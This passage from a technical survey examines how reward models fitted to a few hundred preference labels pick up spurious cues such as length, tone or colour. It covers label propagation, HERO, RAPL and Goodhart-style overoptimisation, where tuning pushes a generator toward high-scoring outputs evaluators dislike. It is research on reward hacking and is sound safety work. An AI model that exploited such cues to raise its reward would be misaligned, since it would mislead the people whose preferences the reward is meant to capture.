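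At the start, the model gives every label a probability of one half, so every example pulls on the model equally hard, with a strength of ½. All the examples pull the core feature's contribution in the right direction, and it grows at the rate β^c/2. For the cue, a share α pulls one way and 1 − α pulls the other way. The net pull is 2α − 1, so the cue's contribution grows at the rate β^s(2α − 1)/2. The model learns the cue faster exactly when

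β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

In words, the cue leads if its strength still exceeds the core feature's after a discount for the examples that contradict it.

The same calculation applies to preference pairs, because a Bradley–Terry fit is logistic regression on differences. Suppose the preferred output has more of the cue in 240 of 300 pairs, so that α = 0.8, and the cue is three times as strong as the intended feature (β^s = 3, β^c = 1). Then β^s(2α − 1) = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is more than β^c = 1, so the cue's contribution grows faster, at a rate of 0.9 compared with 0.5 for the intended feature. In the 240 pairs, the score gap grows at the combined rate of 1.4. In the other 60, it changes at 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the reward model initially ranks those pairs wrongly and their loss rises above its starting value of ln 2.

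With these strengths, the cue leads if it agrees with more than two thirds of the labels. A cue that is no stronger than the intended feature can never lead, even if it agrees with every label. The number of labels doesn't appear in the condition, but it affects how far α can differ by chance from the cue's true rate of agreement. If that rate is 60%, α will exceed two thirds in about 9% of samples of 100 pairs and in less than 1% of samples of 300.

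The theorem covers only the beginning of training. If the same equations are followed further in this example, the intended feature catches up with the cue when each contributes about 0.8 to the score gap. By then the model fits the 240 pairs where the cue agrees with the label well, so their gradients are small, while the 60 contradicting pairs still produce large ones. The cue's contribution eventually settles at ½ ln(α/(1 − α)), or 0.69, while the intended feature's keeps growing. Long training would therefore correct most of the problem here, but only because the intended feature matches every label. A real evaluator's labels are noisier, and with only a few hundred of them people often stop training early to limit overfitting, which could leave the model relying more on the cue than on the intended feature.

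Fazla and Hashemi assume that the network is very wide, so that a fixed linear model approximates its training well, and that it has separate parts for the core feature and the cue. They also studied an ordinary image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. They separated pictures of land birds into bird and background and recorded the classifier's response to each part during training. The response to the background converged much faster than the response to the bird.

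The linear model is exact for a linear head on a frozen embedding. If the intended feature and the cue are orthogonal in the embedding, the strength of each is the square of the distance by which it separates two outputs. A cue three times as strong as the intended feature therefore separates outputs by about 1.7 times the distance. Pretraining fixes both distances before the evaluator has judged anything.

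### The case for and against pretrained embeddings

The optimistic view is that a pretrained network already represents most of what people care about, so a few hundred labels need only select among well-formed features. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out one version of this argument, in which flawed feedback may still be close enough to what developers want for the intended behaviour to be the simplest fit. It cites experiments from 2023 in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. Unsupervised training on task-related material beforehand reliably improved the strong model's ability to recover the correct answers.

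On the pessimistic view, pretraining makes length, style and tone at least as easy to learn as quality. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and towards the styles of particular models. They reduced some of these biases with a linear change to the reward model's internal activations, using very little labelled data. This suggests that at least some cues lie along simple directions that a linear head could easily learn.

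Both views can be true of the same embedding. Whether the reward follows the intended feature or the cue depends on their relative strength and on how often the two favor different answers in the labeled examples. Held-out accuracy can't show which one it follows.

Comparing accuracy with that of a rule that uses only the cue is slightly more informative. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe (a linear head on a model's internal activations) picked the preferred reply in about 61% of 8,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs. A regression on differences in length and activation-vector size was right 52.9% of the time. The probe was therefore using more than length, but the extra eight points could still come from tone or refusal phrases.

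### From 500 labels to 50,000

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) made the most direct attempt to use a pretrained embedding with few labels. They trained a linear probe on activations from just past the middle of a language model, using 500 labelled preference pairs. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 other pairs, and they trained the generator on those labels with DPO and three similar methods. The 500 labels came from general datasets, not from one evaluator.

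Depending on the model, the probe's held-out accuracy was 58–62% on HH-RLHF, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 75–80% on Nectar. The activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers. When asked directly which reply was better, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was at chance on all three datasets, but a probe on its activations reached 58%, 62% and 75%.

Two annotators agree on only about 63% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. By the noise formula from an earlier section, that corresponds to an error rate of about 24% per judgment, so a reward model that captured the shared preference perfectly would predict roughly 75% of the labels. Galatolo and Beloucif regard 60–62% as close to the ceiling because of the 63% agreement, but this puts the ceiling too low.

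To find out how many ordinary labels the method replaces, they kept the probe at 500 labels and trained a second generator directly on 500 to 5,000 original human labels, using DPO on HH-RLHF. A language-model judge compared the two generators' answers to 500 prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the probe-trained generator won, then the percentage that the directly trained one won. The rest were ties.

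| Generator | 500 direct labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14B | 47 – 29 | 47 – 41 | 35 – 56 | 36 – 57 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 38 – 38 | 33 – 39 | 30 – 56 | 26 – 66 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 41 – 30 | 40 – 34 | 33 – 51 | 27 – 62 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 34 – 30 | 36 – 30 | 30 – 43 | 27 – 59 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 28 – 30 | 29 – 27 | 15 – 47 | 13 – 60 |

Direct training overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four of the five generators, and by 1,000 labels for Gemma. The probe improved little after 500 labels. The resulting generator won or tied about 77% of comparisons with its starting model with 250 labels, and about 81% with 500.

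Galatolo and Beloucif also report that IPO, a variant of DPO, often did better with the probe's labels than with 50,000 original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, all ten IPO generators trained on the probe's labels lost to generators trained on random labels. The IPO comparisons are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the probe's labels.

These experiments measured accuracy and win rates, not reliance on cues. When Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels at random, the separation between preferred and rejected replies disappeared. They concluded that the separation reflects genuine preferences, but shuffling would also destroy a separation based entirely on length. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's mistakes were concentrated among pairs of similar length. They interpret these as the most subjective pairs, but a probe that relied on length would show the same pattern.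 On Nectar, the misranked replies did differ in length, and they suggest that training the probe on length-controlled pairs might help.

Label propagation could also strengthen a cue. Suppose an evaluator picks the longer reply 60% of the time, and a probe fitted to 500 of these judgments relies on length so heavily that it picks the longer reply 90% of the time. The generator then trains on 50,000 of the probe's labels, which length predicts far better than it predicted the evaluator's judgments.

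Standard chatbot post-training may also make an embedding less suitable for unusual tastes. On standard datasets, preferred and rejected replies lay up to 40% further apart after fine-tuning and preference training. On PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, the separation shrank or vanished. The evidence for this is mainly plots of the activations, but it fits the pessimistic view's concern that training on majority preferences could make a minority preference harder to read from the embedding while leaving length and tone just as easy to read.

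### Steering a model with 80 examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses even fewer labels and does test for cues. The method prompts a language model with labelled examples and the question of whether each response meets the evaluator's criteria. It records the average activations of the model's attention heads as the model gives the correct verdicts, then searches for the heads that matter most. To score a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads, without changing the model's weights, and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score.

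On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL got 50.1% right with this scoring method and no examples, 76.1% with 12 examples, and 77.2% with 130. Nearly all of the gain came from the first 12, as one would expect if the labels only had to identify something the model already represented. This part of the study measured only accuracy, and the examples came from the same sources as the test pairs.

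The researchers also built PreferenceHack, a benchmark that pairs a good response with a bad one that has an attractive surface feature. GPT-4o-mini made the bad responses longer, turned them into structured lists or gave them an upbeat tone. Each part of the benchmark has 80 pairs for training and 920 for testing. For the three text-only parts, the next table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the good response scored higher.

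| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked directly | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, "Yes" score, no examples | 17.7 | 50.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, steered with 80 examples | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, "Yes" score, no examples | 45.5 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, steered with 80 examples | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |

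The length column supports both views of pretraining. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL almost always chose the longer text, which shows that length was an accessible cue. Eighty labels overturned that preference, but LLaVA-OneVision was at chance with the same number.

However, the response with the surface feature is the bad one in every training and test pair. A model that only learned to prefer shorter texts would score close to 100% on the length part. The pairs also differ in other ways. In the length part, a person wrote the good summary and GPT-4o-mini wrote the bad one. In the positivity part, GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to leave out useful information. PreferenceHack therefore shows that a few labels can remove a known bias in one direction, but not whether they replace it with the opposite bias. Adding test pairs in which the longer response is the good one would help check for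 this.

### The pairs decide what the head learns

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which used no human preference labels for training. The researchers froze several sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and trained a linear head to score a web caption above an altered copy (with a red fence changed to a blue one, for example). They used labelled data only to choose which layer the head should read, and the best layer was four to twelve below the top. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head chose the better response in 72.4% of VL-RewardBench pairs, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

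The same study shows how much the direction depends on the training pairs. The researchers trained two heads on 15,000 pairs each, from the same pool of altered captions. One set contained alterations that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect, and the other contained ones it could not. The heads were nearly tied on one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on pairs that test for invented details, and 63.4% and 56.8% on reasoning pairs.

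This follows from the earlier ridge formula, because different pairs give a different sum of difference vectors. The training settings mattered much less. The researchers tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty and a scaling factor. All of them ranked at least 99.5% of held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs correctly, and choosing among them changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 points.

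The study also measured how much the heads relied on length. About two thirds of the altered captions were exactly as long as the original, but the heads' scores still correlated with response length, and in opposite directions: −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for the 8-billion-parameter model, under the same training recipe. In a test category where length reveals the correct answer, the main 2-billion head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion head 18.7%.

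Pairs that match in length do not constrain how the head treats length. The training method also compared each caption with altered captions of other images, which did differ in length, and the embedding determined how the head responded to those differences. Matching every pair on a suspected cue is therefore not enough to make a reward ignore it. The ties in the previous section do constrain how a reward treats the cue, because their two outputs differ in it.

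Badly chosen pairs can teach a head the wrong cue. A head trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images scored 36.0% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It also picked captions with more invented objects than random selection did. The head had learned to recognise human authorship, which was useless for choosing between two model-written texts. An evaluator who approves hand-written examples and rejects a generator's drafts would create the same kind of pairs.

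All of these heads trained on thousands of pairs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a few hundred.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) introduced FewSTAB, which measures how much image classifiers rely on spurious cues when they learn five new classes from one or five labelled pictures per class. The classifiers had already learned from many labelled pictures of other classes, so they too started with a pretrained representation.

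A captioning model listed the attributes of every picture. FewSTAB then chose training pictures in which each class had its own incidental attribute. All the vases might be blue, for example, and all the bowls green. The test pictures lacked their own class's attribute and, where possible, had another class's, so a vase might be green. Zheng and colleagues compared ten learning methods on these tasks and on randomly drawn ones, measuring accuracy on the class the classifier handled worst.

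All ten methods did worse on the controlled tasks in all three datasets. The table gives worst-class accuracy for ProtoNet, a widely used method that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average embedding.

| Dataset | Pictures per class | Random tasks | Controlled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 52.0% | 32.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.1% | 14.5% |
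| tieredImageNet | 5 | 62.5% | 31.0% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1 | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5 | 75.7% | 60.1% |

Going from one picture to five generally widened the gap, even though accuracy on the controlled tasks also improved. One blue vase differs from one green bowl in many ways besides colour. When all five vases are blue, the other accidental differences average out but the colour remains, so adding labels doesn't remove a cue that all of them share.

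Part of the gap may arise because FewSTAB also selects test pictures with as few common attributes as possible, and such unusual pictures may be harder to classify whatever the training pictures look like. The classifiers were small networks working on 84-by-84-pixel images, so a modern embedding might separate vases from their colour much better.

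## Embeddings trained on one evaluator's feedback

HERO, a method from Hiranaka and colleagues for tuning image models, trains a small embedding on the evaluator's own labels during tuning, rather than relying on a pretrained embedding to capture that person's taste. This embedding can follow the evaluator more closely, but a few hundred labels have to determine both the features and the reward.

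### One round of HERO

The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, leaving a compressed picture that a decoder turns into an image. In each round, the evaluator sorts 64 images for a single prompt into good and bad and picks the best. Hiranaka and colleagues timed their evaluators at about half a second per image, plus three to five seconds to choose the best. At that pace, eight rounds take about five minutes of judging.

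A small network then maps each compressed picture to an embedding of 4,096 numbers. It learns from triplets, each made of the best image, another good image and a bad one. The loss for a triplet is

max(S(best, good) − S(best, bad) + 0.5, 0)

Hiranaka and colleagues describe S as cosine similarity, but the formula makes sense only if S is a distance. Suppose the good image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the best one and the bad image 0.2, as intended. If S is the similarity, the loss is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2, and swapping the two images would reduce it to zero. Training would then push good images away from the best one. If S is one minus the similarity, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.2, which counts as zero loss, as it should. The error is probably only in the notation, since the method works.

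Each image's similarity to the best one is its reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPO uses these rewards to make the generator more likely to repeat the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images. The reward scores only the 64 images that the evaluator has just labelled, so it never scores an unfamiliar one.

In the next round, HERO starts half of the new images, on average, near the noise that produced the best image, and each of the others near the noise of a randomly chosen good image. It adds new noise with a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for the original noise. In the second round, an image's starting noise therefore has a correlation of about 0.95 with the noise it was based on. The starting noises of two images based on the same noise have a correlation of about 0.91, whereas independent draws would have a correlation of zero.

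### What 512 judgments achieved

Hiranaka and colleagues tested four prompts with 512 judgments each. The prompts asked for one blue rose in a vase, a black cat sitting in a cardboard box, a narcissus reflected in a spring, and mountains seen from a train window. The table gives the percentage of images that met written conditions for each prompt, such as that the cat's body doesn't pass through the box.

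| Method | Rose | Cat | Narcissus | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 35.4 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 47.9 | 36.5 | 27.6 | 93.8 |
| DreamBooth, tuned on four chosen images | 47.9 | 45.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| DDPO with PickScore as the reward | 71.0 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 37.5 |
| HERO | 80.7 | 75.0 | 91.2 | 99.5 |

PickScore is a general-purpose reward model trained on 584,000 preference pairs. Tuning on it made the mountain images slightly worse than no tuning, perhaps because most people prefer landscapes without a window frame. That is a good reason to use one's own labels, but just rewriting the mountain prompt reached 93.8% with no labels.

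Three people judged success in the main comparison. Each had supplied the labels for one of the three HERO runs, and then judged every method for that run. When success is a matter of personal taste, the person who gave the labels is the right judge. But the judges could have favoured the method they helped train, and any cue that influenced their labels could also influence their judgments of success.

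A fifth task was to draw normal hands, with five fingers, one of them a thumb, and a possible pose. HERO raised the share of normal hands from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 judgments, in nine rounds of 128 images. An earlier method, D3PO, had reached 33.3% with 5,000 judgments. HERO's total rises to 1,332 if each choice of a best image counts as 20 extra judgments, as Hiranaka and colleagues suggest. They took the D3PO figure from the D3PO paper, so different people judged the two methods and the comparison is only rough.

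*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces D3PO, which applies DPO to each denoising step. If the evaluator prefers one image to another, D3PO treats every step towards the first as better than the corresponding step towards the second, so a single comparison provides 20 training examples. Working step by step also avoids holding the whole denoising process in memory, which would take more than 100 gigabytes. When the images were of hands, the evaluator marked only the deformed ones, and the rest counted as better.

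*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a method without a reward model avoids misspecifying one but leaves no reward model to reuse on new prompts. The generator can still learn spurious cues directly, as with other uses of DPO.

Hiranaka and colleagues changed the reward on the narcissus task to find out which parts of HERO matter. They used 512 judgments each time and checked 200 images.

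| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, no learned embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image, learned embedding | 82% |
| Similarity to the best image, learned embedding (full HERO) | 91% |

Comparing the second row with the third is the fair test of the learned embedding, because both use the average good image. They differ by six points, which could be chance with 200 images per version. Replacing the average with the single best image adds nine points, which is harder to explain by sampling error alone, although training runs also vary. So the choice of anchor seems to matter at least as much as the learned embedding, and the anchor is also an obvious place for a spurious cue to enter.

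### Where a cue can enter

The following analysis of the HERO algorithm uses invented numbers. Hiranaka and colleagues did not test HERO for spurious cues.

Suppose the evaluator approves 20 of the 64 images and rejects the other 44. The images vary in 100 traits that the evaluator doesn't care about, such as snow or a cloudy sky, and half the images have any given trait. Each trait has a 5.8% chance of appearing in at least 14 of the 20 approved images, so about six of the 100 will. On average, the best image has about four of those six.

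The best image also has roughly half of the other traits, any of which can raise its similarity to another image. The remaining labels provide evidence against using most of these traits. If half of the good images lack snow, the network has to place snowless images near the best one, and if half of the bad images have snow, it has to keep snowy images away. The evidence is weaker against a trait shared by 14 of the 20 good images. The 19 other good images and 44 bad ones form 836 triplets, but these all come from the same 64 labels, so they provide less evidence than 836 separate judgments would.

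The generator can learn a spurious cue even if the embedding ignores it. Suppose every good image receives a reward of 0.9 and every bad one 0.2. If snow appears in 14 of the good images and 22 of the bad ones, the snowy images have an average reward of 0.47 and the others 0.35. Each image has received the right reward, but the update favours features that are more common in high-scoring images, including snow. A feature found in all the good images and none of the bad ones would have an advantage of 0.70, so the generator should learn it much faster than snow. Rewarding similarity to the best image can widen the gap for snow, because it also ranks the good images against each other.

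Reused noise is a third route, and it requires no learning. The starting noise affects a picture's layout, such as the position of the horizon or the size of a window. As an extreme case, suppose the noise fully determines a layout, and 14 of the 20 good images have it, including the best one. In the next round, half of the images reuse the best image's noise, so they all have that layout. The other half reuse noise from the good images, so 70% of them have it. The layout's share rises from 50% to 85%. Even if only half of the good images had the layout, its share would rise to 75%, because the best image had it.

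Yang and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because the two images in each comparison start from the same noise. A layout fixed by that noise appears in both images, so it can't predict which one the evaluator prefers.

### Do fresh judgments catch it?

Unlike someone who labels 300 pairs in advance, HERO's evaluator sees how their feedback affects the generator, because they judge its latest images in every round. If 54 of the 64 images suddenly have snow and the evaluator dislikes it, they can approve only snowless images and pick one of those as the best, so that the next round starts only from snowless images. A cue that hardly anyone would notice in separate pairs may also be obvious on a screen of 64 images.

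This is a real safeguard, and I'd expect it to work well against cues that the evaluator minds.

It does much less against cues the evaluator doesn't care about. An evaluator who cares only about the train window will approve snowy and snowless images at the same rate, so nothing pulls the share of snowy images back to 50%. In the extreme case where the noise determines everything, the share wanders from round to round until all the images have snow or none do. Biologists call this process genetic drift. Once every image has snow, the evaluator can't correct this through labels because there are no snowless images to approve. In practice, the added noise restores some variety.

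This kind of drift does no harm on the training prompt, because the evaluator is just as happy with snow. It becomes a problem if the generator later adds snow to a prompt where it is unwelcome.

A rejection also applies to the whole image. An evaluator who marks a snowy image as bad cannot say that the snow was the problem, so the label counts equally against the well-drawn window in the same image. If a cue sways the evaluator's own judgment, more rounds of feedback repeat the mistake, and at half a second per image the evaluator has little time to reconsider.

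The diversity measurements in Hiranaka and colleagues' appendix support both sides. The researchers defined diversity as one minus the average similarity between CLIP embeddings of two images in a batch. HERO's images were only slightly less diverse than the untuned generator's, so the method did not collapse into copies of the best image. But on the cat and mountain tasks, HERO's images were less diverse than those from DreamBooth, which had trained on just four images. An average over whole images is also a poor measure of any one trait, since snow could go from appearing in half of the images to nearly all of them without changing the average much.

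Hiranaka and colleagues warn that the generator may settle on a poor solution if all new images start near the best image's noise. In that setup, success on the cat task varied widely between runs early in training. Success was highest when half the new images started near the best image's noise and half near the noise of the good ones.

The other evidence comes from the evaluators who preferred green and snowy mountains. The task's written conditions covered the window, the train and the rails but not the scenery, yet the preferred scenery spread through the images and carried over to a new prompt. This was a success for personalisation, but a spurious cue could spread in the same way. It is unclear how much of the transfer came from the tuned generator, because the images for the new prompt also started from the saved noise.

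Other designs keep more of the early evidence. HERO trains its embedding on the current round's labels, so by the fifth round the first-round images, in which snow still varied, no longer take part. SEIKO, the method in Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, refits its reward in every round to all the feedback collected so far. It also penalises the generator for moving away from both its previous version and the original, and adds a bonus for outputs whose reward is uncertain. For a linear reward, the bonus is proportional to

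√(φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ)

where φ is the output's embedding, Σ sums φφᵀ over all labelled outputs, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, a direction of unit length that no labelled output has explored gets a value of 1, and one that 64 outputs have explored gets about 0.12. The bonus steers the generator towards outputs unlike those the evaluator has already seen, which works against the narrowing that reused noise produces.

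Another option is to restart the generator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a basic round for language models in which the generator starts from its original checkpoint and learns from a newly trained reward. Repeating this round would discard any drift in the generator but keep the labels.

### Sharing the features between users

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, a more recent method for personal image generation. All users share 50 visual dimensions, instead of the features being learned from one person, and each user has only 50 weights. To find the dimensions, Bai and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark which of about 512 attributes, such as art styles and colour palettes, were present in each of 50,000 images. A second network compressed those attributes to 50 numbers. They chose not to give each user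 a weight for every attribute because so many weights would overfit.

PAT averaged 77.1% accuracy on 50 held-out pairs from each of 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image preferences. Accuracy was also 77.1% for users with 31 to 60 training pairs, compared with 69.3% when everyone had the same weights. Increasing the number of dimensions from 20 to 50 added about two points, and increasing it to 100 added nothing more.

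By Cover's count, even 50 weights can fit nearly any answers to 60 pairs, so PAT also needs a ridge penalty that pulls each user's weights towards the average user's. A coincidence in one person's history can distort the reward only along the shared dimensions. This restriction rules out many accidental cues, but not blueness, because colour is one of the attributes behind those dimensions.

PAT leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of each image over 30 steps to raise the user's reward. A wrong weight can therefore spoil an image but does not damage the generator. GPT-5.5 preferred PAT's images to the untuned generator's in 63.0% of comparisons. The figure was 58.5% for PPD, an earlier method that infers a user's taste from four pairs and tunes the generator on the result.

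GPT-5.5 inferred each user's taste from ten of that user's recorded choices. If a user's chosen images happened to be blue, both the reward and the judge could favor blue images, which would then win even if the user had no preference for blue. Asking the users themselves would have avoided this problem.

### Robots that learn what to look at

The closest parallel to HERO is RAPL, a robotics method introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Like HERO, it uses the evaluator's labels to train an embedding and then rewards similarity to approved examples. The evaluator ranks three videos of a robot at work, and training adjusts the last layer of a pretrained image network so that videos the evaluator values similarly lie close together. RAPL then rewards new behaviour for its closeness to the nearest of ten good demonstrations. The incidental traits of any one demonstration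 should therefore matter less than those of HERO's single best image, though traits common to all ten would still affect the reward.

In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A program with access to the true reward ranked 150 triplets. The robot succeeded about 70% of the time with RAPL, but at most about 10% of the time with an ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings. Maps of what each network responded to suggest that this was because the ordinary model attended to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL attended to the objects and the goal. With 300 rankings, the ordinary model attended somewhat more to the objects, but still strongly to the arm.

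The comparison was unequal because RAPL had the ten demonstrations as extra information. But five other embeddings used the same kind of similarity reward and also stayed at around 10% or below, so the demonstrations alone can't explain the result. RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

In a harder version, the table also held cubes, and the objects came in several colours that did not matter to the evaluator. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time. Irrelevant colours are easier to ignore than a colour that predicted every training label, as colour did in the cube experiments of Hwang and colleagues.

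In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried RAPL on a real robot arm with a real evaluator. They trained the embedding on 20 rankings per task, used the resulting reward to produce 200 artificial rankings, and used DPO to tune the robot on those artificial rankings. The evaluator then graded the robot's behaviour in 15 set-ups per task. The table gives the share of set-ups in which the evaluator approved of the behaviour.

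| Training | Cup, by the handle | Fork, by the handle | Bag of chips, by the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials per cell, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, but RAPL's lead over the ordinary reward trained on the same 20 rankings is large on all three tasks. Needing only 20 rankings saves time, since collecting 200 for one task took about a day. However, the artificial rankings could strengthen a spurious cue, as in the label propagation of Galatolo and Beloucif.

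## How the generator exploits a learned cue

A reward can predict nearly all of an evaluator's judgments and still train the generator to produce outputs the evaluator would dislike. The labels cover outputs that the original generator tends to produce, but optimisation favours outputs with exceptionally high scores, and the evaluator may never have judged anything like them. The reward may therefore predict preferences less accurately on the tuned generator's outputs than on outputs like the labelled ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this difference in accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap.

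### A small weight and a rare picture

Suppose an evaluator cares only about composition, and the learned reward is

r = composition + 0.2 × blueness

In ordinary pictures, the two features are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward ranks 94% of pairs of ordinary pictures the same way composition alone would, so held-out accuracy would hardly reveal the cue. But one picture in 1,000 is almost entirely blue. Its blueness is 50, and its composition is −3 because there is so little in it. It scores 7, which an ordinary picture almost never reaches.

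A feedback set of 300 pairs contains 600 pictures, and there is a 55% chance that none of them is all blue. If the evaluator had rejected even one all-blue picture, the fit would have sharply lowered the weight on blueness, because the prediction would have been badly wrong for a pair that differed hugely in blueness. The table shows what best-of-N does with the uncorrected reward.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is all blue | Average score of the pick | Average composition of the pick | Composition if no picture were all blue |
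|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.98 | 1.94 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.64 | −0.73 | 3.18 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7.00 | −3.00 | 3.78 |

The faulty reward is useful for up to 100 candidates. Between 100 and 1,000, overoptimisation nearly doubles the score while composition falls below that of a picture chosen at random.

The weight on blueness is the same in the last column, but it does almost no harm there at any N. The damage depends on the weight multiplied by how far the generator can push the feature. Blueness can add 10 points (0.2 × 50), whereas composition rarely adds more than 4, so a very high score is easier to reach through blueness.

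Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem, which can appear suddenly as the penalty's strength β falls. About 3% of the ideal tuned generator's pictures would be all blue with β = 2, 40% with β = 1, and 99% with β = 0.5.

Both columns of composition illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several mechanisms behind the law. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever score and goal are imperfectly correlated, and it explains why the best of 1,000 ordinary pictures scores 3.31 but has a composition of only 3.18. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between score and goal no longer holds at extreme values, as in the all-blue pictures. The paper compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence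 Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true and a spurious part, and gives a two-output example in which tuning lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The effect of optimisation then depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

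If the error in the learned reward is independent of the true value, both have light tails and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some generators reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the original generator. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs in one output in a billion. A generator that produces such an output one time in a thousand raises its average reward by 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.013. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average reward by at most 0.16 points.

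*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that if the gap between a measure and the goal is normally distributed, the correlation between the two weakens only very slowly as one maximises the measure. The correlation can turn negative if the gap follows a power law.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two general-purpose reward models. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 chatbot answers. A direct search for high-scoring token strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. So these rewards seem to have light tails.

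Light tails should prevent overoptimisation if error and value are independent, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in their reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are related. If large errors, upward and downward, occur only among mediocre outputs, the highest scores will go to mediocre outputs even if the errors average zero at every level of value. In the blueness example, too, the pictures with the largest error have the worst composition.

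None of these measurements used a reward fitted to a few hundred labels, and such a reward could have different tails. A bounded reward, such as HERO's cosine similarity, can't have a heavy tail. But compressing the scores of an unbounded reward would not help with best-of-N, since the ranking would stay the same and the all-blue picture would still score highest.

### Accurate rewards, failed tasks

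The founding experiment on this problem is the 2022 study by Tien and colleagues. Its generators were programs that controlled simulated robots in three tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward took the evaluator's place.

To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert program's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of recordings, which gave 780 pairs from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings, and used it to train a robot for a million steps.

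| Task | Training pairs | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
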